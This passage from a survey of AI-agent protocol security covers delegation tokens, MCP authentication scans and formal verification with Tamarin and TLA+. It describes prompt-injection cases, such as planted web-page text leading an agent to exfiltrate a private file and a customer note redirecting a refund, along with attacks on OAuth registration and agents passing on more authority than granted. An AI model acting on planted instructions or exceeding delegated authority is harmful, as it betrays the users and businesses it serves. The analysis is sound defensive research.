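- Each agent that passes authority on adds a delegation block with the recipient's name, the narrower permissions and a reason.
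- The agent that does the work may add a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost.

In Prakash's example, a user's system grants permission to search and to send email for 30 minutes, with a ceiling of 500 cents. A coordinating agent delegates only search to a research agent, with a ceiling of 100 cents. The research agent sends the whole chain with its call to a search tool. The tool's server looks up the first signer's public key, checks every signature and tests the call against the limits in every block. If a block adds email back, raises the ceiling or extends the expiry time, the check fails. The server can thus test sₖ ⊆ … ⊆ s₀ without asking an authorisation server.

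The cryptography comes from Biscuit, an existing token format with public-key signatures. An older format, the macaroon, also lets any holder restrict a token's permissions, but checking a macaroon takes the same secret as making one, so every verifier could forge tokens. OAuth has a procedure for exchanging one token for another when an agent delegates. Prakash argues that the new token doesn't record the original chain, but Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) write in *Delegation Without Trust* that the procedure does record it. The OAuth standard defines an optional field for the current and earlier actors, which may explain the disagreement.

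AIP adds little delay. In ten test runs in which one agent delegated to another, its cryptography took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, and calls to the language model took almost all the rest.

The evidence for AIP's security is limited. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six scripted attacks repeated 100 times each, so they mainly confirm that the software enforces its own rules. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. It missed the other two because it doesn't limit delegations or require a reason for them. AIP checks only that the reason isn't blank.

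Prakash acknowledges several things the design doesn't prevent. An agent can misuse permissions it really has, and a thief can replay a token until it expires, though the preferred lifetime in AIP is under an hour. A completion block is the agent's own claim unless someone else countersigns it. The token sets a spending ceiling but doesn't track the running total, so an agent with a £50 ceiling could order several £50 refunds unless other software keeps count.

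Mutual authentication is only partly in place. Agents with a domain name rely on TLS certificates. Short-lived sub-agents are identified only by a public key, and AIP leaves mutual authentication for them to a later version. Prakash also argues that someone who hijacks an agent's website can't forge the document listing its public keys, because the agent signs that document. This protects a verifier that already knows the agent's key, but a new verifier gets the key from the same document and has nothing to check it against.

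### What people have deployed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. MCP added OAuth in March 2025 and, in June 2025, a check that a token was meant for the server receiving it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have adopted the later rules.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that many haven't. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, contacted each one, and identified 7,973 live MCP servers. They checked 100 of these manually and found one false positive.

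| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, a company's customer database meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. An earlier scan by the security company Knostic, which Prakash cites, found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers. The two scans may have sampled different kinds of server, so the difference in their results isn't a reliable measure of progress.

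Zhou and colleagues then examined the OAuth servers for flaws. They could test only 119, and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. The most common kind, on 96.6% of the servers, concerned dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register itself and choose the address to which the authorisation server will send codes. Some servers accept any address from anyone, so an attacker can register its own address, lure a user to the genuine approval page and receive the user's code. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the exchange and knows the secret.

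This attacker is weaker than Dolev and Yao's because it can't read or alter traffic between other parties. It only needs to send web requests, host a page and trick a user into following a link. As in Lowe's attack, the protocol accepts the attacker as a legitimate participant.

The researchers found a flaw in every server they tested, but their sample was less likely to include better-protected servers. They selected servers that offered dynamic registration, the feature behind the most common flaws, and had to leave out 316 because of strict corporate access controls. The study also predates the July 2026 revision, which deprecates dynamic registration in favour of a public web page where each client describes itself. Servers can keep dynamic registration for compatibility, so the flaws won't disappear quickly.

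In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server also acted as a client of another service, such as Notion. Each link then had its own authorisation. Some servers enforced PKCE on the first link but not on the second, and this omission would not show up in a proof about the first link.

Dantuluri and Sundi apply a stricter standard. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. They consider four threats: an agent tricked into misusing its authority, a stolen token, an agent that acquires permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They also list eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each step, revoking it promptly and making access decisions outside the model.

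Dantuluri and Sundi found that three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, stopped none of the threats by default and met none of the requirements. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three threats. But the researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model, and judged CrewAI and AutoGen from their code and MCP from its specification. The three frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, so a developer may add the missing checks.

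Some of the ratings for MCP are also doubtful. The paper's two tables differ on MCP's support for key rotation, revocation and audit records. Both give MCP the top rating for short-lived tokens, which the specification only recommends. The paper is by employees of VotalAI, who have a commercial interest in finding gaps because the company sells a product for controlling agents.

They also built a small broker that issues a narrower token at each delegation, ties it to the receiving program's workload identity and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The protection depends on the workload identity, because a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's certificate. A compromised sub-agent that is allowed to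 pay refunds can also still pay the wrong customer unless the token names the account.

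## What have formal checks of agent protocols found?

Formal analysis of agent protocols is new. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's security, described formal verification of the protocol as a largely open problem and suggested adapting ProVerif or Tamarin to it. Several groups have since published formal work on how agents delegate, pay and ask for approval. Some test, as Lowe did, whether an attacker on the network can defeat a cryptographic exchange. Others assume secure connections and look for failures in how programs handle the messages. Nobody appears to have published a Casper/FDR model of an AI-agent protocol, so the evidence comes from other tools.

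### Proofs about delegation and approval

*AITH* (Chen, 2026) used Tamarin to check a protocol that gives an AI agent continuing authority to act for a person. The person signs a certificate once, with a post-quantum signature. Software called a boundary engine then compares each action with the certificate's limits, using six checks that enforce hard limits and maximum rates and decide when to refer an action to a human. The protocol sends out a revocation notice to withdraw the authority, and links its log entries with hashes so that tampering can be detected.

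Chen reports that Tamarin verified all five of the paper's security theorems against a Dolev-Yao attacker. Chen supplies the Tamarin model and a reference implementation on request, and readers need the model to rerun the proofs or see how it represents the boundary engine.

The single signature makes the protocol fast, because the boundary engine can perform 4.7 million checks a second without cryptography. But the signature is evidence only that the person agreed to the limits, not to a particular refund. Chen also says that revocation takes effect within one second, but a Dolev-Yao attacker could block the revocation notice, like any other stop order. The agent would then stop on time only if the boundary engine also refused to act when updates stopped arriving.

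In a simulation of 100,000 operations, the engine allowed 79.5%, referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. These shares depend on which operations and limits Chen simulated, so they are weak evidence of how well the protocol would withstand an attack.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, assumed an attacker who controls the agent as well as the network. Many agents hold a reusable secret, such as an API key, and anyone who takes over the agent once can keep using that secret afterwards. Yu and colleagues keep the secret away from the agent. For the £80 refund, their protocol would work roughly like this:

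1. The payments agent proposes one exact operation, including the amount and the account.
2. The authoriser, usually a person with a signing device, reviews the proposal and signs a grant for it. The grant contains a hash of the operation and a fresh value, and it carries a key that unlocks the banking secret.
3. A separate program, the custodian, checks the grant, unlocks the secret and uses it for that operation. The agent receives only the result.

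The paper defines seven properties, four of which concern an attacker who controls the agent and the network. Every operation must trace back to an authorisation, be the operation that the authoriser approved, and stay within the approved bounds, and the secret must not leak through the agent. The other three protect the secret if someone copies the custodian's storage, reads its memory while it works, or obtains an older secret.

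Yu and colleagues proved six of the seven properties by reduction, showing that an attacker who could violate the property could also break the underlying cryptography. Protection against someone who reads the custodian's memory depends on special hardware. The proofs don't cover how the authoriser decides. A misled agent can still propose a harmful refund, and all the properties hold even if the authoriser approves it.

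In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) also treated the agent as the attacker. They modelled an approval protocol and several weaker designs in Tamarin, and all 53 statements they checked came out as expected. They cite Jiang and colleagues' Tamarin analyses of agent payment protocols. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a Tamarin model of an attestation protocol that gives signed evidence about the properties of large generative models.

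Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) illustrates what a proof about signatures would leave open. A shopping agent that uses AP2 relies on two signed mandates, one proving to the merchant that the user authorised the purchase and the other proving to the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so the parties agree on the data, in the terms used earlier, and nobody can use the approval of one basket to pay for another. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found replay flaws in the first version, the sort that a check of injective agreement looks for. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added defences against replay.

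Aviv and colleagues then analysed version 0.2 without a formal model. They assumed that nobody can forge a signature and that every program follows AP2's cryptographic rules, but still catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated the eight on their own testbed because no complete public deployment existed. Their main conclusion is that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted, because product pages, tool results and other agents' messages influence the purchase before anyone signs it.

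### Turning a specification into a model

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes that kind of influence in its formal model. Its system, AgentThread, grew out of one that *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) described three months earlier. AgentThread covers MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol. ANP gives agents identities that others can verify. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to agents that write code.

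The attacker starts with Dolev and Yao's powers and gains three more:

- It can put instructions into a tool's output, a web page or another agent's message, and the receiving agent may follow them.
- It can forge or inflate a description of what a tool or agent is able and allowed to do.
- It can widen authority as agents delegate, by passing on more than the original grant allowed.

Zheng and colleagues write their models in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its starting states and the steps it can take. In symbols, a model has the form

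Spec = Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

Init describes the starting states. The box means "always", and the rest means each step either follows the rules in Next or changes nothing. A security property is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

Turning a specification into Init and Next takes four stages. People first collect the protocol's documents, data formats, example code and software kits, and rank them in case they conflict, with the specification's own rules at the top. A partly automated tool then extracts each rule, noting who it applies to, where it comes from, and whether it is a "must", "should" or "may".

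The third stage converts the rules into records of possible steps. In one MCP record, the software that runs an agent calls a file-reading tool. The step depends on the model's context and the available tools, and it sets the variable local_file_read to true. The record includes a note that the specification neither requires nor forbids this step. In the last stage, a compiler turns the records into TLA+. If a rule has two possible readings, the compiler includes both.

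MASTA's scores revealed that a model written by AI may misrepresent the protocol. AgentThread addresses part of this problem by rejecting any record that cites a passage missing from the source document, and by linking every step in the finished model to its source. A reader can therefore check a doubtful step, but the tool can't detect a rule that somebody has quoted correctly and misunderstood.

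### From a violating trace to a test

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, tests an invariant in each state that a finite model can reach and prints the steps that lead to a violation. FDR instead compares sequences of events with a specification process. Zheng and colleagues run TLC separately for each invariant because it stops at the first violation.

One of AgentRFC's invariants requires that an agent's credentials stop working when its session s ends:

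session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

In the MCP model, TLC found a trace in which a credential remains valid after its session closes, even without an attacker. AgentThread labels each step as the protocol's, the environment's (such as a token expiring) or the attacker's, which shows which failures occur in ordinary use. MCP recommended limits on a token's lifetime but did not require them, so Zheng and colleagues count this as a gap in a recommendation. They used the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 version has no session identifier, so applying this check to it would need a new definition of when access ends.

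AgentThread then runs the trace on real software. A hand-written adapter translates each TLA+ step into a call to the protocol's software development kit or a test server. The program makes the calls in order and checks the invariant after each one. If the trace needs a function that the software lacks, such as a way to revoke a credential, the researchers record its absence from the source code or data types. The 80 implementation tests include both executed traces and missing functions. Seeing the software reach a bad state is stronger evidence than finding that a protective function is missing, because another part of a deployment may provide the missing protection. The researchers found one such case in MCP, where the web connection made up for a gap in how the protocol handled sessions.

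### What the single-protocol checks found

Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each of the five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 failed, ten passed, and ten didn't apply or weren't checked. All five protocols failed the same four checks: revoking credentials, obtaining explicit consent, keeping a complete log, and refusing by default when something goes wrong. The earlier AgentRFC study had reported 33 failures and 42 implementation tests.

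Tests on software confirmed 12 of the 35 failures. This may be an undercount because the paper's two tables disagree. The main table lists the Agent Client Protocol's failures as problems in the specification only, but the summary of tests lists six of them as present in the software too.

Most of the failures described in the paper are not breaches of a specification. The researchers call a failure a breach only if the specification uses "must" for the behavior in question. If it uses "should", they report a gap in a recommendation, and if it doesn't address the behavior, they report a design gap. A2A's failures on delegation, consent, logging and credentials are all design gaps, so an A2A implementation could follow every rule in the specification and still fail these checks.

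The clearest breach concerns MCP, whose specification says that servers must sanitise their tools' output. The reference software kit, which is used to build servers, does no sanitising, and five samples of injected text passed through it unchanged. Three official reference servers, to which the rule applies directly, also passed on the researchers' test text unchanged.

How a server should comply is less clear. Sanitising text for a database means neutralising characters that the database would read as commands. An instruction in ordinary English has no such characters, and a server can't determine which sentences the agent will treat as instructions. The server tests counted only texts that arrived unchanged, so they don't measure how often a language model would follow an injected instruction.

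The choice of properties affects the totals as well. AgentRFC expresses the requirement for a complete log as

audit_count ≥ msg_count

in every reachable state. A protocol that doesn't require logging will obviously fail this, and a careful reader of the specification could predict it without TLC. The formula also compares only totals, so a system that logged one message twice and the next not at all would pass. Zheng and colleagues reply to the general objection that reading the text doesn't show whether the system can reach a bad state, and doesn't produce a trace to test. This is a better defence for failures that involve several steps than for a missing rule about logs.

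The results also depend heavily on which documents the researchers start from. AgentRFC expands ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and calls its specification the least mature of those it studied. The later paper examines the Agent Network Protocol and rates its built-in security the strongest of the five. The two sets of ANP results are therefore not comparable, and the change from 33 failures to 35 is not evidence that the protocols got worse.

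Zheng and colleagues also compiled 35 records of who is responsible for each protection across four of the protocols. They found 32 gaps, including 18 where the specification makes somebody responsible but the software kit provides no way to enforce the protection. ANP's identity verification was the only security control with both a responsible party and working enforcement.

### Authority that may only shrink

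AgentRFC's rule for delegation says that no agent may grant what it didn't have. For every two different agents a and b,

delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

where delegation[a][b] is the set of permissions that a gives b, and original_caps[a] is the set that a had originally.

In the A2A model, TLC found a trace that violates the rule in two steps. One agent delegates a permission to a second, and the attacker then causes the second agent to pass it on beyond its own original grant. For example, suppose that the shop has an agent whose only permission is to track parcels. The planning agent temporarily lets it read customers' orders, and it passes this permission to a third agent. Then

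delegation[tracking][third] = {read orders}
original_caps[tracking] = {track parcels}

and the first set isn't contained in the second. A2A has no rule against this step because it doesn't define limits on delegated authority.

The trace points to a gap, but the formula may be too strict. If original_caps means what an agent had at the outset, as the name suggests, then the formula forbids agents from passing on any authority they received from another agent. The chain rule sₖ ⊆ … ⊆ s₀ from the previous section would let the tracking agent pass on its authority, since the third agent gets no more than the tracking agent received. Prakash's AIP tokens also allow this. The step could be an attack or ordinary subcontracting, depending on what the planning agent intended, and A2A has no standard way to express that intent.

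A violation like this needs only three agents, so a small model can find it. A pass is weaker evidence because the models allow at most 12 operations, and the A2A model contains four agents and three permissions. AgentThread has no equivalent of Lowe's proof for his repaired protocol, so its ten passes don't rule out failures in larger deployments.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose enforcing the rule in credentials. Each stage in an agent's life, from its developer to the running program, would sign a set of permissions no wider than the one before. A later mistake in a company's policy settings then couldn't give the agent more permissions than its credentials allow. The paper describes the architecture but leaves the cryptographic proofs and performance tests to later papers.

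### Failures that appear when protocols meet

Zheng and colleagues start their account of combined protocols with a case from the security company Snyk. An agent used one MCP server to fetch a web page containing hidden instructions, which led it to read a private file through a second server and send the contents out through the first. Both servers worked correctly, and every message had the right format. The harm came from the agent's ability to use both servers, neither of which had access to the whole sequence.

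To model such cases, AgentThread combines the steps of two protocols and adds a bridge, the software that carries information between them. The bridge can read, change or do only what is on a set list. If TLC finds a violation, the trace shows which of these powers made it possible.

In the main example, coordinating software receives output from an MCP tool and directs several agents through A2A. In the trace, text planted in the tool's output influences the coordinator, which then gives another agent more authority than its original grant allowed. Neither protocol's log contains the full sequence, because the coordinator belongs to neither protocol. In the refund example, the planning agent would be in the coordinator's position if it read a customer's note through a tool and then sent the payments agent a task.

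Thirty of the 43 security checks on combined protocols failed:

| Combination | Checks | Failures | Tests on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| MCP and MCP, one server behind another | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 5, of which 4 only inspected code or data types |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | None |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | None |
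| A2A and A2A, across organisations | 4 | 2 | None |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | None |

Twenty-one of the 30 failures, including all seven for MCP and A2A, come from combinations that the researchers examined only as models because they had no production software that bridged these protocols. A company that builds its own bridge may add the missing checks, and the models can't show how many companies do.

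The failure rate also depends on the list of checks. AgentRFC tested five combinations and reported violations of 20 out of 21 invariants. AgentThread added three combinations and 12 checks that a bridge stays within its assigned powers, for instance that it doesn't invent credentials. Its failure rate is 70%, compared with 95% in AgentRFC, but this doesn't mean that combinations became safer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure estimates how many real deployments are vulnerable.

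There is better evidence that interactions between components can cause security failures than there is for how often they do. Cortier and Delaune showed in 2009 that two cryptographic protocols can each be secure but fail when used together, and SPDM's mode-switch attack depended on an interaction between parts of one protocol. AgentThread's failures involve text and permissions instead of keys, but they also arise because one component relies on something that another doesn't guarantee. Fixing them is partly an organisational problem because, although a flaw in MCP can be reported to its maintainers, no specification makes anyone responsible for the bridge.

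The researchers modelled protocols only in pairs, because the number of states grows too quickly with three. The refund already involves two agents as well as a banking tool and an approval service. Checking each pair could miss a failure that needs all of their connections at once.

### Secure channels as a starting assumption

AgentThread assumes transport security. Its models track sessions, credentials, permissions and log entries, but not the encrypted terms that an attacker can intercept and recombine. AgentRFC rates the protocols' transport security as complete because they inherit TLS. But TLS usually doesn't identify the caller, and many of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found didn't authenticate callers at all.

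AgentRFC's identity rule forbids any action by an unauthenticated party, which treats authentication as a yes-or-no property of each party. Needham-Schroeder would pass such a test even during Lowe's attack, because Bob counts Alice as authenticated. Finding that error requires modeling the messages, as Casper and Tamarin do.

A proof of authentication would likewise not reveal most of AgentThread's failures. In the two combinations that involve ANP, agents can verify each other's identities, yet six of the eight checks fail. Verifying an agent's identity doesn't prevent it from passing on planted text or granting too much authority. The shop would therefore need one kind of check for the exchange that establishes who is calling and another for what the programs may do afterwards.

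Formal methods can also prove that planted text has no such effect, if developers restrict how they build the agent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes work by Garby and colleagues on a small programming language that includes calls to a language model and tracks where information comes from. They proved a form of noninterference, meaning that untrusted inputs can't influence trusted actions. The theorem doesn't cover whether the program finishes, so planted text might still make an agent hang. It also applies only to programs written in that language, so it doesn't cover an agent that passes everything it reads to a model and carries out whatever the model chooses.

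## Which kinds of agent compromise does the model cover, and which does it miss?

An attacker can interfere with the refund by tampering with the network, by taking part as a dishonest participant, by stealing an agent's key, or by planting text that an agent will read. Symbolic analysis copes well with all of these except planted text. To compare them, suppose the payments agent B sends a nonce N to the planning agent A, and A signs it together with the details of the refund:

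1. B → A: N
2. A → B: S_A(N, A, B, £80, account)

In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) use this example, without the amount and the account, to work out which assumptions an authentication goal needs. Their goal is recent agreement on N, and they consider three possible assumptions: A's key is secret, B's key is secret, and N is fresh. The goal needs only A's key to be secret and N to be fresh. An attacker who has A's key can forge the reply, and if B ever reuses N, an attacker can replay an old reply.

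| Attacker | Can standard symbolic analysis express it? | Does agreement hold? | Does the shop pay the right refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the attacker lets the messages through |
| Dishonest participant with its own key | Yes | Yes, between the two honest agents | Yes, unless the shop relies on a false statement from that participant |
| Thief with the planning agent's key | Yes, with a rule that reveals the key | No, for requests in the planning agent's name | No, because the thief can write the request |
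| Author of text that steers the planning agent | Only by treating the agent as fully honest or fully dishonest | Yes | No |

### Outsiders and dishonest participants

An outsider can't produce A's signature or reuse an old reply, so B accepts a request only if A made it in reply to B's current nonce.

The Dolev-Yao model includes insiders. Dolev and Yao's saboteur was an ordinary user of the network, and Lowe's attack works only for someone with a valid key. Basin and Cremers (2010) make this assumption an explicit rule in *Modeling and Analyzing Security in the Presence of Compromising Adversaries*. When an analyst asks whether B can rely on A, the attacker may hold the long-term keys of everyone except A and B. In the refund example, that could include the courier company's agent, a supplier's agent and any number of customers' agents.

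This also covers collusion. The attacker in Basin and Cremers's model has a single store of knowledge, so anything the courier's agent learns is immediately available to the supplier's agent, whereas real conspirators have to find each other, communicate and agree on a plan. If A and B are honest and their protocol withstands this attacker, it also withstands any group of dishonest agents working together.

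Deployed protocols have had flaws that only an insider could exploit. In 2005, researchers found one in PKINIT, a public-key extension of the Kerberos login protocol that was already in wide use. According to Mittal and Thakkar, an insider could relay a client's request to the authentication server under the insider's own name and learn the session keys. One proposed repair put the client's identity into the server's signature, much as Lowe put Bob's name into message 2.

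A's signature in the refund exchange already covers both names, so B will reject a message that A signed for the courier's agent, because it names the wrong receiver. But the courier's agent can still lie in its own name, because agreement doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. If the agent falsely states that the coat has arrived at the warehouse, the shop may refund a coat it never got back, though it will have the signed message as evidence of who misled it.

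### An attacker with a stolen key

In the basic model, each party is either always honest or always under the attacker's control. Basin and Cremers object that this hides the difference between early and modern key-exchange protocols, as well as any benefit from keeping keys in tamper-proof hardware. Their framework lets the analyst choose which data the attacker can obtain, from whom, and when. The data may be long-term keys, session keys, the random numbers that a party generated, or the working memory of an unfinished run. In slides for a talk on the same work, Cremers and Basin (2010) count 96 attackers that result from these choices.

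Several properties with separate names then turn out to be ordinary secrecy or authentication against different attackers:

| Property | Keys that the attacker may obtain | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy in the usual Dolev-Yao model | Those of parties outside the run | Secrecy |
| Forward secrecy | Anyone's, once the run is over | Secrecy |
| Resistance to key-compromise impersonation | That of the party whose conclusion is under test | Authentication |

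A thief who has the planning agent's key can answer any new nonce, so the payments agent may accept a request that the planning agent never made.

If the thief instead takes the payments agent's key, the payments agent (B) can still rely on requests from the planning agent (A). Mittal and Thakkar's analysis shows that B's conclusion about A doesn't depend on B's own key.

Mittal and Thakkar also analyse a version in which A doesn't sign its reply but encrypts it under two keys that it shares with B. A forger then needs both keys, so the guarantee holds as long as at least one of them stays secret.

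Basin and Cremers built their rules into Scyther, an automatic analysis tool, which rediscovered many known attacks and found a new one on HMQV, a key-exchange protocol. In the new attack, the attacker reads a run's working memory. *Know Your Enemy* (2014), a later journal article on the framework, ranks protocols by which attackers they withstand and corrects some comparisons in earlier papers. Such an analysis would suit an AI agent that keeps its signing key in a hardware module but its session keys in ordinary memory, where they are easier to steal.

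Forward secrecy protects conversations from before the theft, while post-compromise security concerns what happens afterwards. *Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, 2018) describes the latter as healing, meaning that once the parties complete a session without the attacker's interference, the stolen key no longer gives the attacker any advantage. The Signal messaging protocol does this by repeatedly running new Diffie-Hellman exchanges and mixing each result with the previous key. An attacker who stole the old key but missed an exchange can't compute the new key.

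To recover this way, the parties must carry a new secret from one session to the next. An AI agent that starts every task from the same saved files and keeps nothing afterwards can't do this. No agent can recover while the attacker interferes with every session.

### An agent that follows the protocol and asks for the wrong thing

Suppose nobody has stolen a key, but a customer's note contains text that the planning agent treats as an instruction. The agent puts the account number from the note into its request instead of the one on file. The payments agent sends N, and the planning agent signs N, both names, £80 and the wrong account number. The payments agent checks the signature and pays.

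Every authentication property holds in this exchange, even though the money goes to the wrong person. The trace contains Running(A, B, n) and Commit(B, A, n), and n includes the wrong account number in both. The two agents agree on the data, and the commit matches exactly one run, which took place seconds earlier. If the approval service also agreed to n, agreement holds there too.

In Mittal and Thakkar's terms, this run isn't an attack, because it doesn't violate the goal. Their possible assumptions concern keys, values and channels, so none would rule it out. Requiring two keys wouldn't help either, because the planning agent would use both.

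In a Casper file, line 0 is the instruction that tells A to contact B. The attacker in Casper's model cannot affect this instruction, but a prompt injection can influence it. The attacker then controls some of the planning agent's choices without having any of its secrets. Because the planning agent is one endpoint of the protected exchange, no protection on the channel can prevent this partial compromise.

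*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to the way agents handle input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls all go into one context. Markers separate them, but the model processes everything as a single sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in a web form. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by fixing the query's structure before adding the user's text, but ordinary language has no such structure to fix.

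Training and filtering reduce the risk but don't remove it. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that tested twelve published defences of this type against attackers who could adapt to them. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Narisetty and colleagues also report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded on coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may well do better. But an honest party in a symbolic model is assumed never to depart from its role, and that assumption is false if even a few attacks succeed.

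The planning agent has to read customers' notes to learn what they are returning and why, so the shop can't solve the problem by hiding the notes from it. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, because what the agent reads is supposed to affect what it does. They found that existing benchmarks mostly leave these tasks out. Some defences therefore score well by suppressing information that a working agent would need.

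In the Snyk Labs case, which involved tools instead of a payments agent, planted text on a web page led an agent to send out a private file. According to Zheng and colleagues, the user had asked only for a summary of the page. If the agent's connections to both MCP servers had used flawless mutual authentication, each server would have correctly confirmed that its request came from the user's agent.

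Snyk advised treating MCP servers as untrusted third-party code, testing them for common bugs and isolating them from the main system. This limits the damage one bad server can do, but neither server in this case was bad. Zheng and colleagues argue that the missing rule, which neither server could enforce alone, was that content from the network must not authorise reading a local file and sending it out.

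### Neither honest nor dishonest

An analyst can include the steered planning agent in a standard model either as an attacker, which can do anything within its powers, or as one of the other participants, which all follow the specification. *X Men*, a paper on protocols that involve people, calls this a "black&white" view.

If the analyst models the planning agent as honest, the model leaves out runs in which a customer's note determines the account number. The tool can then report that it found no attack even though customers can redirect refunds.

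If the analyst treats the planning agent as dishonest, the attacker gets its key, and the guarantees about its refund requests no longer hold. This also exaggerates the attacker's power, because planted text might cause the agent to name the wrong account, but it can't extract a signing key that the language model can't read or turn off a check that ordinary software performs. Since nearly every useful agent reads outside text, treating all such agents as dishonest would leave few pairs of agents for a proof to cover.

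In their formal work on agents, Yu and colleagues accept this drawback. They let the attacker control the agent and base their guarantees on the person who approves each operation and the program that holds the secret. AgentThread instead gives the attacker the added power to plant text, but assumes the connections are secure.

### Models of people who make mistakes

Researchers had already faced this dilemma with human users. Someone who types a password into a fake website isn't the attacker, but isn't following the protocol either. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) includes such people in Tamarin models and defines an error as any departure from the person's role in the protocol, whatever the reason.

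Protocol models usually assume an infallible human who follows the role exactly. An untrained human is the other extreme, someone who doesn't know the protocol and "may blindly follow any adversarial instruction". This person can make up a value, send anything they know to anyone, and accept and remember anything they receive. No protocol can protect a secret that an untrained human knows, because the attacker can ask for it.

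Between these extremes, Basin and colleagues define rule-based humans, who may do anything a few guidelines don't forbid. One guideline is to enter a password only on a particular device. Another is to accept a transaction shown on a screen only if it matches the one the person wrote down beforehand.

The researchers then tested login and payment protocols in which a person uses a computer that the attacker controls and a clean personal device, such as a phone. They asked whether an instruction that the server accepts as the person's really came from that person. Where a protocol had no step for sending an instruction, they added one. The table gives the results for four designs:

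| Protocol | Infallible human | Untrained human | Human who compares the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Auth, where the person presses OK on the device | Yes | No | No |
| MP-Auth, where the person types in a code that the device displays | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google 2-Step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phoolproof | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first version of MP-Auth, the attacker submits a different payment and the device displays it, but the person can press OK without looking, so the guideline about comparing details doesn't help. Basin and colleagues therefore replaced the button with a code that the person has to copy from the display, where it appears next to the payment details. A person who also compares the details will notice the wrong payment, but an untrained human will copy the code and approve the payment anyway.

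Phoolproof works even with an untrained human because the person enters the instruction on the clean device, which signs it. The attacker's computer can only pass the signed instruction on. However, the property requires only that the person sent the instruction, so it still holds if an attacker talks someone into entering the wrong payment. Basin and colleagues explicitly assume that the transaction a person has written down reflects what the person intends.

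These models are the closest precedent for steered agents. Like the human in these models, a language model relies on other software for encryption and signatures, and may act on instructions from the wrong source. A designer could also use the method to ask which few rules an agent must obey for a guarantee to hold. For the planning agent, one candidate rule is to compare the account number in each request with the one on file. A later paper, *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022), arranges combinations of human threats in a lattice, from weaker to stronger, and checks which ones a protocol can tolerate.

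A rule-based human in these models never misapplies a rule, but a language model given the same rule in its prompt may break it.

### When language models run the protocol

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which language models controlled the authentication steps. Each agent issued itself a decentralised identifier. A shared public ledger linked the identifier to the agent's public key, so the agent could change keys without asking a certificate authority. Other parties vouched for the agent in signed credentials that could describe its role or permissions. Two agents authenticated each other by proving that they controlled their identifiers and checking each other's credentials.

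Ordinary programs created and checked the signatures, but the sequence of steps was written in English in each agent's system prompt. The language model decided which program to call, what to send, and when the other agent had proved enough. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues chose this design partly because a language model can interpret credentials written in free text, and partly so that agents could adapt the process, for example by authenticating in only one direction when the situation allowed.

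Tests of the design covered three processes and used OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. In two of the processes, an agent authenticated itself to an issuer in its own organisation and obtained a credential, and each model attempted each process 100 times. In the third, agents from different organisations authenticated each other over A2A, and each model made ten attempts.

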